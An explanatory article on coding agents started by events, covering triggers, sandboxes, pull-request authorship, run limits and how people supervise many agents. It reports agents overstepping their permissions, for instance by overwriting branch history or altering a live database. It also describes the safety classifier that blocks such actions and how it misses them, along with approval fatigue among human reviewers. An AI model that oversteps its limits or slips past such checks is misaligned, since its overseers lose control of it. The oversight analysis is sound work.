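# Coding agents started by events: how they work and how people supervise many of them

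## Background: coding agents, pull requests and what a trigger changes

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read code, edit files, and run commands and tests until it judges the task done. For most of 2025 a person started each agent by typing a request. Since early 2026 several companies have offered systems in which an event starts the agent instead, such as new code added to a project, a chat message, a timer or a service failure. The agent starts work with nobody watching, and an engineer typically sees the result only when there is a finished proposal to accept or reject. Engineers disagree about who, or what, should check these proposals, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a code change reaches users.

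### How a change reaches users

A repository is a shared store that holds a software product's source files and a record of every edit. GitHub hosts many repositories, and most commercial coding agents connect to it.

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes. To fix this, an engineer first makes a branch, a parallel copy of the code where edits affect nobody else, and corrects the calculation there. The engineer then pushes the edits, which means sending them from their computer to the shared repository. Finally, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that shows colleagues every line it would add or remove.

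Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the product with the change included and runs the team's automatic tests. One test might put two discount codes into a basket and check the total. CIOL's *Anthropic's Claude Ship Takes On The Work* says these checks are meant to ensure that new changes do not break existing functionality. That is a narrower aim than ensuring that the change is good. CI tests only what somebody thought to test, so it can pass a change that nobody needed, or one that fixes the discount in a way that will cause trouble next year.

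Review is supposed to cover the rest. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually approves. Branch protection is a set of repository rules that enforce this process by blocking a merge until named checks or approvals are in place. For sensitive code such as payments, a team can also name a code owner, a person or team whose approval the rules require for any change to that code.

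After approval, the merge adds the change to the main code, and deployment then puts the main code on the servers that customers use. In many teams deployment follows the merge automatically, so the approval is the last decision a person makes before the change reaches customers. If the new code causes problems, the team merges a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. Teams accept some risk at approval in large part because reverts are usually quick. But a revert restores only the code, so the shop still has to find and refund the customers it overcharged in the meantime.

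### Prompting an agent and letting an event start it

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. A program around it supplies the task and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a test, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats, sometimes for hours, until the model writes an answer that contains no request.

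Engineers commonly use such a system in what The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently* calls a "prompt-and-monitor" workflow, in which the engineer gives an instruction, examines the output and writes the next instruction. This works but takes constant attention. The engineer's computer can also limit the work. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by two engineers from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, put the limit for agents on a person's own machine at one or two tasks at a time. Cursor moved its agents onto separate virtual machines in the cloud, and by May 2026 those agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests that the company merged internally.

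Even when an agent runs elsewhere, a person still has to start it. A team can remove that step by setting up an automation, which is a saved combination of a trigger, instructions, tools and permissions. The trigger is the event that starts the agent, and each execution is called a run. The trigger determines when a run begins, and the instructions determine what the agent does during it. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a journalist had ChatGPT monitor an email account. Any new email could start a run, but the instructions were selective, and only three messages led to an alert. A software team can likewise choose between a narrow trigger and a broad one with strict instructions.

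At Cursor, an alert from PagerDuty, a service that notifies the engineer on duty, starts an agent that investigates the logs and looks for recent changes to the code (Ma, 2026, *Build agents that run automatically*). The agent then posts a message in the team's Slack chat with a pull request containing a proposed fix. The engineer on duty can therefore start by judging a proposed fix, instead of reading the alert, opening the logs, forming a guess about the cause and perhaps then prompting an agent to write the repair.

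Jonas Nelle, who helps lead engineering for these agents at Cursor, spoke to TechCrunch when the company launched its Automations feature in March 2026. He said people are still involved but no longer always start the work: "They're called in at the right points in this conveyor belt." Digital Watch's *Cursor launches tool to automate agentic coding workflows* contrasts this with an engineer tracking dozens of processes at once. Nelle acknowledged that "anything that an automation kicks off, a human could have also kicked off". On his account, starting agents automatically helps by changing which tasks are worth giving to a model. Every morning at Cursor, an agent reviews recently merged code, finds areas that lack tests, writes and runs some, and opens a pull request. Few engineers would remember to ask for that daily. The Hans India reported that, according to Cursor, hundreds of automations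 run every hour.

This is a vendor's description of its own product, and much depends on what "the right points" are. Somebody has to choose the review points, where work waits for a person's decision, and then staff them. The conveyor belt picture also leaves out a loss of context. An engineer who prompts an agent knows what the request was and why, and has often seen a few wrong turns along the way. The reviewer of an unattended run (one that nobody watches while it happens) lacks this context and has to work out why the change exists as well as whether it is correct. Ma acknowledged part of the difficulty in the post, saying that coding agents let every engineer produce much more code, while review, monitoring and maintenance had not sped up to the same extent. Cursor's answer was to use automations for those stages as well.

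### How the products arrived

Repository events could start programs long before coding agents existed. GitHub Actions, generally available since November 2019, runs commands from a team's configuration file whenever a chosen event occurs. Rule-based bots also respond to events by proposing changes. For example, Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019, opens a pull request when an outside library that a project depends on has a new version. Engineers therefore had years of practice reviewing pull requests that no person wrote. But these bots make one kind of change by fixed rules, so reviewers soon learn roughly what to expect. A language model's pull requests are harder to predict because it can respond to the same event by editing any file in any way.

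In 2025 coding agents moved into the cloud. In May, OpenAI released a research preview of its Codex cloud agent, GitHub announced a Copilot agent that works on issues (written bug reports and requests) that a person assigns to it, and Google opened its agent Jules to public testing. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) introduced a way to hand Codex a task from a Slack channel, and on 20 October Anthropic brought its agent Claude Code to the web. A person still had to request each task, but could then close their laptop while the agent worked.

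Schedules came next. On 2 February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the new Codex app for macOS and highlighted its Automations feature for scheduled tasks. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI was still working on cloud-based triggers. On 13 February, GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows, which connected a language model directly to GitHub Actions. A team describes a task in plain language, a tool converts the description into an ordinary Actions workflow, and an agent does the work when the event occurs. The agent is Copilot's command-line version unless the team picks another. Early uses included sorting incoming issues and finding out why CI had failed. The agent has read-only access by default. In the public preview, which GitHub opened on 11 June, a separate job scans all proposed changes before they take effect.

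Cursor launched Automations on 5 March, between those two GitHub releases. Its triggers included schedules, Slack messages, new issues in the project tracker Linear, merged pull requests, PagerDuty incidents and webhooks, which are messages that one web service sends to another when something happens. Ma called Bugbot, Cursor's existing review agent, "in many ways the original automation", since it already ran whenever someone opened or updated a pull request. So at Cursor, event-triggered agents were reviewing code before they were widely writing it. In March, one of the company's own automations also rated each pull request for risk, approved the low-risk ones and assigned up to two reviewers to the others.

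Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), dated 9 March, introduced a team of agents that examines every pull request for bugs. It explained that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were only being skimmed. Anthropic wrote that approving them was "still a human call". On 14 April the company added what it then called routines and now calls scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) lists three ways to start one, which are a schedule, a request from another program, or an event on GitHub. Developers had already been doing much of this with cron jobs, the timers built into many operating systems, on machines they had to maintain. The first daily limits ranged from 5 runs on the cheapest eligible plan to 25 for teams and enterprises, with more available as extra usage.

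OpenAI caught up over the following months. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), from 23 April, describes Codex doing recurring work at set times and returning the result for a person to review. *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026), from 25 August, reports that paying ChatGPT users could also have prompts start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. According to Fraza's *ChatGPT отримав нову функцію* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the GitHub events include changes to a pull request, and ChatGPT may ask a person to confirm before it changes outside data or sends a message. OpenAI's current documentation, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, covers reviews that a person requests in a comment and reviews that start automatically.

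By the autumn, agents that start without a prompt were a standard feature of the large coding platforms. GitLab already had automations that respond to events, and its *Keep recurring work moving with scheduled automations* announced a beta of scheduled ones in November. GitLab's reason was that work which waits for a person stops when that person is away. The scale had also grown. Cursor's Projects, which Lindh presented in *Introducing Projects* on 10 September, has one coordinating agent that delegates to thousands of others over months and does recurring work without being prompted.

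On 23 November Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, whose agents can review pull requests, repair them, and approve those that a team's policy allows. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), it combines the existing Code Review with two agents in beta. PR Steward fixes failing CI checks and responds to reviewers' comments, but cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve pull requests under a policy that the team keeps as a file in the repository. In an example from Tom's Guide's *Claude can now write, review and approve its own code*, a team might let a small documentation correction go through automatically but hold a change that involves sensitive financial information for a person. A developer can start the process with a command, or an administrator can turn on review and repair for a whole repository, so that every pull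 request triggers them.

An example from Anthropic shows how quickly a question can now lead to a merged change. Misleading documentation had confused a customer, and a product manager asked Claude Tag, another of the company's agents, whether a fix was already underway. Claude Tag opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the correction was merged into the main code that evening.

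Eight months after approval was described as "still a human call", an agent could approve changes, though practice elsewhere has not necessarily changed along with the products. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's announcement that "most teams want a person to approve every change". Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode.

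There are roughly three views on who should check code changes. Some engineers think a person should read every change before it merges, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Others would have people review only the changes that written rules class as risky, and let agents approve the routine ones. A third group would have tests and review agents check individual changes, while people work on the tests, the rules and the failures that get through.

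## How an event becomes a proposed code change

Suppose that the online shop with the discount codes has a monitoring tool that counts errors at checkout. At 03:00 the count passes a limit that the team chose, and the tool raises an alert. PagerDuty wakes the engineer on duty. The same alert starts a coding agent, which reads the service's logs and the team's recent code changes and then opens a draft pull request with a fix. (A draft is a pull request that its author has marked as not ready to merge.)

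This scenario combines two published examples, the incident automation that Ma described at Cursor and the alert-triage example in Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks. A team could build it in much the same steps with Cursor Automations, Claude Code scheduled tasks or GitHub Agentic Workflows. The products differ in how the alert reaches the agent, what the agent can access and whose name the fix is submitted under, and these differences affect the engineer who has to judge the fix.

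### What the team writes beforehand

In all three products, someone has to write the agent's instructions in advance, in ordinary prose. For the shop, the instructions might tell the agent to read the last hour of error logs and every change merged in the past two days. If one of those changes explains the errors, the agent should write the smallest fix, add a test and open a draft pull request that links to the alert. If none does, it should post its findings in the on-call channel and leave the code alone.

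Cursor's documentation recommends instructions that include rules for different situations and criteria for when the agent should open a pull request, comment or do nothing. Anthropic says the instructions must be self-contained and explicit about what success looks like, since the agent works alone.

Cursor and Anthropic store the instructions, trigger and other settings in the user's or team's account. A person can fill in a web form or describe the automation to an agent, which fills in the form. Cursor added the `/automate` command for this in June 2026, and Claude Code has a similar command, `/schedule`.

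GitHub keeps the automation in the repository as a text file with two parts. In the example GitHub published in February, the first part sets a daily schedule and gives read-only access to the code, issues and pull requests. It permits one output, a new issue whose title begins "[repo status]". The second part is a few lines of plain-English instructions for writing a short status report with recent activity and next steps.

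GitHub's *Compilation Process* describes how a compiler converts this file into an ordinary Actions workflow. The compiler checks the settings, works out which jobs the run needs and in what order, and writes a second file for Actions to execute. It also replaces the version labels of outside components with identifiers for the exact code, because somebody could later move a label to different code. The resulting workflow runs on the same machines and under the same company policies as the team's other Actions jobs.

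The compiler leaves the English instructions as text, and each run loads them afresh, so an edit to the wording takes effect the next time the agent starts. An edit to the trigger, permissions, tools or network rules takes effect only after somebody recompiles the file. An engineer at the shop could therefore reword the instructions on GitHub's website in a minute, but would have to recompile the file to give the agent access to a new log service.

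Because the files sit in the repository, a team can also review changes to an automation like any other code, as GitHub recommends. This seems a real advantage over scheduled tasks in Claude Code. Each of those belongs to one person's account and is not shared with teammates, so a colleague may have no chance to read the instructions before the task opens a pull request. Cursor lets a team own an automation. Team members can then see it, but only administrators can manage it.

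### The event arrives

An event reaches the vendor as a message from another program. For some services, the vendor has already built the connection, and the team only picks the event from a list. For anything else, the team sets up the other program to send a web request to an address that starts the run.

| Kind of event | Cursor Automations | Claude Code scheduled tasks | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
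|---|---|---|---|
| Code and pull requests | GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket Cloud | GitHub events such as pull requests and releases | All standard GitHub Actions events |
| Timer | Preset intervals or a custom schedule | Hourly at most, or once at a set time | Every five minutes at most |
| Chat | Slack messages, emoji reactions and new channels | By web request | By web request |
| Issue tracker | Linear, and labels or comments on GitHub issues | By web request | GitHub issues; Jira and others by web request |
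| Service failure | PagerDuty and Sentry | By web request | By web request |

Cursor has the most ready-made connections. The shop's team would choose PagerDuty's "Incident triggered" event, and could choose separate events for acknowledged or resolved incidents. Sentry, the other failure source, collects software errors.

In Claude Code, each scheduled task can have its own web address and secret token. A monitoring tool starts the task by sending a request to that address with the token and a short text. An older version of Anthropic's guide uses the example "Sentry alert SEN-4521 fired in prod." The reply contains a link to the new session, so an engineer can watch the agent work.

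GitHub's equivalent carries a named event and a set of labelled details, and GitHub lists Jira, PagerDuty and Slack among the systems that can send one. Anthropic's token can only start one scheduled task, whereas GitHub's needs permission to write to the repository's contents, or a broader permission. A team that pastes GitHub's token into a monitoring tool gives that tool more access than it needs to raise an alert.

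Rules in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, can also start GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude when a work item is created, gains a label or changes status, according to Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record*. The team then manages the trigger in Jira, without having to set one up with the agent's vendor.

Timers are simpler, but they don't always start a run on time. Anthropic warns that a run set for 9:00 can start several minutes late, and suggests a time such as 9:07. If a team writes only "daily" in a GitHub file, the compiler picks a time based on the file's location in the repository. This spreads the load and keeps the time the same when someone recompiles the file.

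The event that starts a run also determines what the run can usefully do. Cursor's own security review starts once a pull request has merged into the main branch. According to Ma, this lets the agent take longer to look for subtle problems without holding up the merge. But any vulnerability it finds is already in the main code.

### Filters decide whether the event counts

Most events are irrelevant, so each product lets a team filter them before an agent starts. For the 03:00 alert, the monitoring tool has already done much of this filtering, since it sends an alert only when errors pass the limit.

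Claude Code can filter pull requests by author, title, description, branches, labels, and whether the pull request is a draft or has merged. A pull request must meet every condition the team sets to start a run. One type of filter uses a pattern that must match the whole field, so a team that enters "hotfix" to catch every title containing the word will catch only pull requests titled exactly "hotfix". The others won't start a run, and no error will appear.

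Cursor has separate triggers for opening a draft pull request, opening a finished one and pushing new edits, so users do part of the filtering when they choose a trigger. Slack triggers accept keywords or patterns. Without a keyword or pattern, the agent starts only for top-level messages in a channel, not for replies in threads.

GitHub can also check the state of the repository before it starts an agent. GitHub's *Triggers* describes a setting that searches first and skips the run if it finds a match. This would help the shop, where an alert that fires every ten minutes until somebody fixes the problem could otherwise produce six competing pull requests by 04:00. If the agent labels its pull requests, the team can tell GitHub to skip the run whenever an open pull request already has that label. A team using the other products can ask the agent to look for duplicates, as Cursor does for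 bug reports, but the agent has to start before it can check.

Other GitHub settings stop an automation after a deadline or require a person's approval before the run starts, though with a night-time alert the run might then have to wait until someone is awake to approve it. These checks happen before any model runs, so a rejected event uses few resources. They can still clutter the run history. For example, when a team makes an agent respond to a command in comments, GitHub starts a run for every comment and then skips those without the command.

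### A fresh machine, a copy of the code and the instructions

Once the event passes the filters, the vendor prepares a computer in the cloud and copies the code onto it. Anthropic makes a new copy of each selected repository for every run. The agent normally starts from the main code, but if a pull request started the run, it usually gets the version in that pull request. Teams can also provide a setup script that installs whatever the product needs, and Anthropic saves the result so the script does not have to run each time.

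By default, Cursor gives an agent no code for some triggers, including Slack messages and timers. That works for an agent that only summarises discussions, but an agent without code cannot edit files or open a pull request. Whoever sets up the 03:00 automation therefore has to check that it includes the shop's repository.

At GitHub, a run is a series of separate Actions jobs. An early job checks conditions such as whether the person who triggered the event has sufficient access. The next job prepares the event's text and confirms that the compiled file is up to date. The agent then runs in a container on a virtual machine. Later jobs inspect its output, carry out the actions it requested, and write a summary. The agent has 20 minutes by default, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, but a team can allow more.

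The agent then receives the saved instructions and details of the event. Claude Code treats the saved instructions as the agent's assignment, but it puts text from a web request inside a block marked as untrusted data. The agent should not act on that text unless the instructions tell it to. This protects against hostile messages, but it can also keep the agent from acting on legitimate ones. If the shop's instructions said only to fix checkout problems and never mentioned the incoming alert, the agent would treat the alert as background and might look for a different problem.

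GitHub leaves more of this to the author, who writes a placeholder in the instructions wherever a detail of the event should appear. For the shop, those details could be the name of the failing service and the time of the first error.

### Tools, network access and memory

The agent now reads, edits and tests in a loop. In the shop's case, the error message contains the name of the function that looks up a discount code. The agent searches recent merges for that function and finds a change from the previous afternoon, which made the lookup read each code's expiry date. The first failure in the logs is at 02:50, just after a nightly clean-up job deleted the expired codes. Checkout crashed for any basket that still held a deleted code, because there was no expiry date to read. The agent writes a test with such a basket and confirms that it fails. It then changes the function so that a missing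 code gives no discount, and the test passes.

The agent needs access to the logs, which are usually stored outside the repository. Cursor's own incident agent reads them from Datadog, a monitoring service, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Anthropic offers the same kind of connections, called connectors, and includes all of a person's connectors in a new scheduled task unless they remove some. An agent that only needs logs may therefore also be able to write to the issue tracker.

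Network rules also limit the agent. By default, a Claude Code run can reach package registries (public libraries of reusable code), the large cloud providers and common development sites, and requests to any other address fail. Connectors are exempt because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. If the shop kept its logs on its own server and nobody had added the address or a connector, the agent would have to reason from the code alone, and the engineer would learn this only by opening the transcript.

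GitHub's default is the most restrictive. The agent has read-only access and receives none of the repository's stored passwords and keys, and a firewall blocks addresses that the settings do not allow. The shop's team would have to declare the log service and supply a credential for it. Cursor's defaults allow more tools. Its agents can open pull requests and operate a browser, so the shop could ask for a screen recording of a successful checkout with the fix. With an extra setting, an agent can also approve other people's pull requests.

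An agent may or may not be able to use what it learned in earlier runs. Cursor gives every automation notes that persist between runs, unless somebody turns this feature off. The agent can add or delete notes, and people can read and edit them, but a wrong note persists until someone corrects it or the agent deletes it. After the night's incident, the agent might record that the clean-up job runs at 02:50, which would save time if checkout failed at that hour again.

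GitHub offers several kinds of memory for agents, which a team has to turn on. GitHub's *MemoryOps* describes a cache that lasts seven days, files on a separate branch for long-term records, and a comment on an issue or pull request that the agent keeps updating. An agent can use memory to spread a long job over many runs. For example, it might convert 10,000 records at 500 a run, saving its position each time, and finish after 20 runs. Anyone with access to the repository can read these stores, so they are unsuitable for passwords or customer data.

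Claude Code normally starts each run as a new session with a new copy of the code. An earlier run can leave traces, such as a pull request or a Slack message, but the instructions have to tell the agent to look for them. A run inside a project, Anthropic's feature for ongoing work, can instead continue an earlier thread.

### The proposal, and whose name it carries

A run can end with a pull request, a comment, a message or nothing. GitHub has an explicit output for reporting that no action was needed, so a team can tell an agent that decided to do nothing from one that stopped before finishing. A Claude Code run can also stop partway to wait for a person's permission, which may take a while at night.

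When a Claude Code agent changes code, it pushes the changes to a new branch whose name begins with `claude/`, unless its instructions name another branch. In GitHub's system, the agent cannot push its changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the system exports the agent's edits as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. A separate job with write permission then fetches the latest main code, applies the patch on a new branch and opens the pull request. If colleagues have merged other changes in the meantime, the job tries to combine them with the agent's. If it cannot, it opens the pull request from the older version of the code, and a person has to resolve the conflict.

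GitHub opens these pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent cannot override this. It also allows one pull request per run and at most 100 changed files, unless the team raises the limits. Some files are off limits by default, including those that list the outside libraries a product uses. If a faulty library had caused the checkout failure, this rule would apply to a fix that installed a newer version.

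Products differ in which account opens the pull request. Claude Code acts as the person who created the scheduled task, so its commits (saved sets of edits) and pull requests appear under that person's GitHub account, and its Slack messages come from their linked Slack account. Cursor also uses the creator's GitHub account for pull requests from a private automation, but it opens those from a team-owned automation as `cursor`. In either case, Cursor's comments, approvals and Slack messages come from its own accounts. By default, GitHub uses a bot account belonging to GitHub Actions.

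So the engineer on duty may find a fix that appears to have been written at 03:08 by a colleague who was asleep. This is confusing, and it also interferes with review rules, because GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. If the engineer on duty created the automation, and it opens the pull request under their account, they cannot give the approval the repository requires and may have to wake somebody else. If a bot opens the pull request, the same engineer can approve it alone, even though they wrote the instructions that produced it. Teams that rely on review by a second person should probably decide before the first alert whether pull requests will come from the creator's account or a bot's.

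The agent can also inherit its creator's privileges. Anthropic relies on GitHub's branch protection to control where a run can push, and GitHub applies those rules based on the creator's access. If a senior engineer can bypass a rule, their agent can too. Anthropic skips the runs if the creator's connection to GitHub expires, which could happen when they change jobs, and turns the task off after 72 hours.

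### What the engineer on duty finds

With a setup like Cursor's, the engineer opens Slack and finds the text of the alert with a link to a pull request. In the shop's case, the pull request changes a few lines of the discount function and adds the test. If the instructions asked for it, its description names the previous afternoon's change as the likely cause and links to the alert. Ma reported that the automation had significantly reduced response times at Cursor but gave no figures.

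A proposed fix may arrive without CI results. GitHub ignores most events caused by its own Actions bot so that automations do not trigger each other in an endless loop. As a result, a pull request from an agentic workflow does not start the team's tests until somebody configures an additional token. The agent may have run tests on its own machine, but the engineer has only the agent's report of them. A pull request opened under a person's account starts CI as usual.

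The engineer still has to choose between merging the fix and reverting the previous afternoon's change. Either would stop the crashes, but reverting might be safer for someone half awake, since the older code had been running without trouble. The agent's fix also makes a business decision that nobody asked the agent to make, because a customer whose code has expired will now pay the full price without any warning.

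If the description leaves doubts, the engineer can check the record of the run, which remains after the vendor no longer needs the machine. Anthropic keeps each run as a session that a person can open, read and continue with further instructions. GitHub keeps the agent's output for 90 days and can also keep the exact prompt and a log of network requests. These records show what the agent did, but a run can end normally without completing its task.

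### Counting the runs

An overnight alert starts one run, but pull requests start far more because every matching event starts its own session. According to Anthropic, two updates to one pull request start two independent sessions. The second agent starts without the first one's findings and may repeat its comments.

Suppose a team opens 40 pull requests a day and updates each one three times. Two automations run on every update, perhaps one to look for bugs and another to check the documentation. That makes 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 runs a day, or 320 if the automations also run when a pull request first opens. No engineer requests these runs individually, and their number would double if the team's agents doubled its pull requests.

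Some of the 240 runs may not finish. In June, Rahel_Arabella (2026) complained in *Cursor Automation*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, that new pushes had begun to cancel earlier runs. Cursor's staff confirmed that the change was deliberate. When a new event arrives for the same branch or pull request, Cursor now stops the unfinished run to avoid working on outdated code. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes the same default for pull requests, though not for pushes to a branch. If the shop's engineers always made their three updates in quick succession, only the last pair of runs on each pull request would finish, leaving 80 complete runs.

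The cancellation seems sensible for pull request reviews, as few people want comments on code that no longer exists. But it caused problems for Rahel_Arabella, whose workflow requested a separate code scan of 10 to 15 minutes with each push and needed every scan to finish. Three scans that used to run in parallel now had to run one after another, which took 30 to 45 minutes. At the time, Cursor had no setting to turn the cancellation off, but said it planned to add such controls.

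Limits on how many runs can start are a separate problem. Anthropic at first capped runs per day and now caps them per hour, with separate limits for each way of starting one. Once GitHub events reach the cap, it drops any more that arrive that hour instead of queuing them. The dropped events are the latest ones, which may well include the final version of an important change. GitHub does not automatically retry failed runs either, so a team that needs every change examined has to check that each one was.

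GitHub's defaults would create a different bottleneck, because they allow each AI engine, such as Copilot or Claude Code, to run only one agent job at a time across all of a team's workflows. If each of the 240 runs took ten minutes, they would need 40 hours of agent time a day, so the team would have to change the setting. The runs would also add to the team's bill. GitHub then metered Copilot in premium requests, and in February it estimated that a Copilot run typically used two, one for the work and one for a safety check, so 240 runs would use 480 a day.

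These routine runs can also prevent the urgent one from starting. Scheduled tasks in Claude Code draw on their owner's usage allowance. If the day's reviews have exhausted it and the organisation has not turned on paid extra usage, Anthropic rejects further runs until the allowance resets. The 03:00 alert would then wake the engineer without starting an agent.

A stuck run can have a similar effect, with less warning. In the forum thread *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule*, the user varunt reported that an hourly automation had stopped in March while daily ones carried on. Cursor's staff found that one run had never registered as finished. Cursor does not start a scheduled agent while the previous one still appears to be running, so it had skipped every hourly run since. The staff's fix was to delete and recreate the automation.

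The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to start agents on fewer events. Engineers often push several unfinished versions before they want feedback. If each of the shop's two automations ran only once per pull request, when it was ready for review, the team would have 80 runs a day and wouldn't need to cancel any. But the agents would miss any later changes, including those engineers made in response to the agents' comments.

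## What supervising many agents asks of one person

The shop's 80 daily runs start without anyone's help, but many will stop partway or end with something for an engineer to do. When a run needs permission, the agent waits until someone opens the session and answers. When a run ends in a draft pull request, the agent has finished and only the change is held up, but customers keep running into the fault until an engineer merges a fix.

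A message in a chat channel might not stop any work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that checks each new deployment for errors and posts a go or no-go to the release channel. A no-go has no effect unless somebody is responsible for reading it. In an escalation, the agent instead passes the case to a particular person. For example, Cursor's risk-rating automation assigns reviewers to a pull request that it has not approved.

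A run can end normally with its task unfinished, so some runs that need attention don't trigger an alert. So someone also has to decide how often to read the transcripts of runs that look fine.

### Permission prompts and auto mode

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or access the network. The 03:00 run would stop at its first command because nobody is awake to approve it. A scheduled task on Anthropic's cloud therefore normally starts in auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions in the person's place.

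Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks in which the classifier comes last. Any rules the team has written apply first, and these can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's answer. Reading files and editing the project's code then go ahead without a check, apart from a few protected files. The classifier checks whatever remains, mostly commands and network requests. By default it blocks many actions, including deploying to the live service, switching off CI checks and merging a pull request that no person has approved. It lets the agent push code to the repository it is working in and open a pull request that matches its task.

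The classifier works from the person's messages and the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile text. A quick first pass outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through it and clears most false alarms.

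When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way. Suppose the shop's agent tried to change the live database so that checkout could find the deleted discount codes. The classifier would probably block this, and the agent might edit the discount function instead. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and teams cannot change these thresholds. A permission prompt then waits in the run's session until someone answers it.

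In an interactive session, an engineer can clear many blocks by naming the exact action they want. A scheduled task's saved instructions don't count as that kind of approval, so the shop's team can't use a prompt written in March to approve a risky command for whoever is on duty in November.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The agent usually needs only one retry after such a block. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone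 who reads every prompt carefully.

Few people seem to check permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands. So Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

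Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. But the decline over a session fits approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with approval prompts switched off, which also suggests that people tire of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections only ask for a change to the plan, but people evidently push back when asked about work they care about.

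Asking a person to review actions more often can make a system less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a simulation, without human reviewers. Turan labelled 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and a combination of fixed rules and a language model scored the risk of each. Every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, which caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

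When the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, sending it every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and 42% is still a bad result. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The model does show that a team judging a rule for when to call in a person has to count the harmless actions it flags as well as the dangerous ones, because both use up the reviewer's attention.

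Engineers mostly want some check-ins from agents, but not constant ones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

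The survey led to Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to stop and ask. The idea is attractive but depends on developers making those decisions carefully. In testing, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user already has an approval rate well above 90%, apparently without reading much of what they approve.

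### How many agents one person can keep busy

Prompts take seconds to answer, and most of the time that agents cost a person goes elsewhere. A useful way to count it comes from robotics. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, considered an operator in charge of several robots. Each robot works acceptably on its own for a while, which they called its neglect time, and then needs some of the operator's time, which they called interaction effort. The share of the operator's day that one robot takes up is its attention time divided by the whole cycle. One divided by that share gives the fan-out, the number of robots the operator can run at once:

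fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time = unattended time / attention time + 1

If a coding agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an engineer's attention, each cycle lasts 35 minutes, so one engineer can keep 35 / 5 = 7 agents busy. If the engineer also spends 20 minutes reviewing each result, each agent needs 25 minutes of attention in a 55-minute cycle, and the number of agents falls to 55 / 25 = 2.2.

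More capable agents don't necessarily raise the fan-out. An agent that works alone for an hour may produce twice as much to read, and if the time the engineer spends on it also doubles, to 50 minutes, the fan-out is still 2.2. Faster review would help more. Cutting the review of the original 30-minute job from 20 minutes to 5 would let one person run four agents.

Starting agents by events helps less than it might seem to. Suppose a trigger removes all 5 minutes of prompting, which raises the fan-out from 2.2 to 30 / 20 + 1 = 2.5. The engineer did not ask for this change, though, and has to find out why it exists. If that takes 5 minutes, the fan-out is back at 2.2.

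Olsen and Goodrich expected something like this. They divided the operator's attention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They thought understanding the situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. They also warned that software that chose the next robot for the operator might make this step longer, because the operator wouldn't know why it had chosen that robot. An engineer who gets an alert at 03:00 about an unfamiliar pull request is in much the same position.

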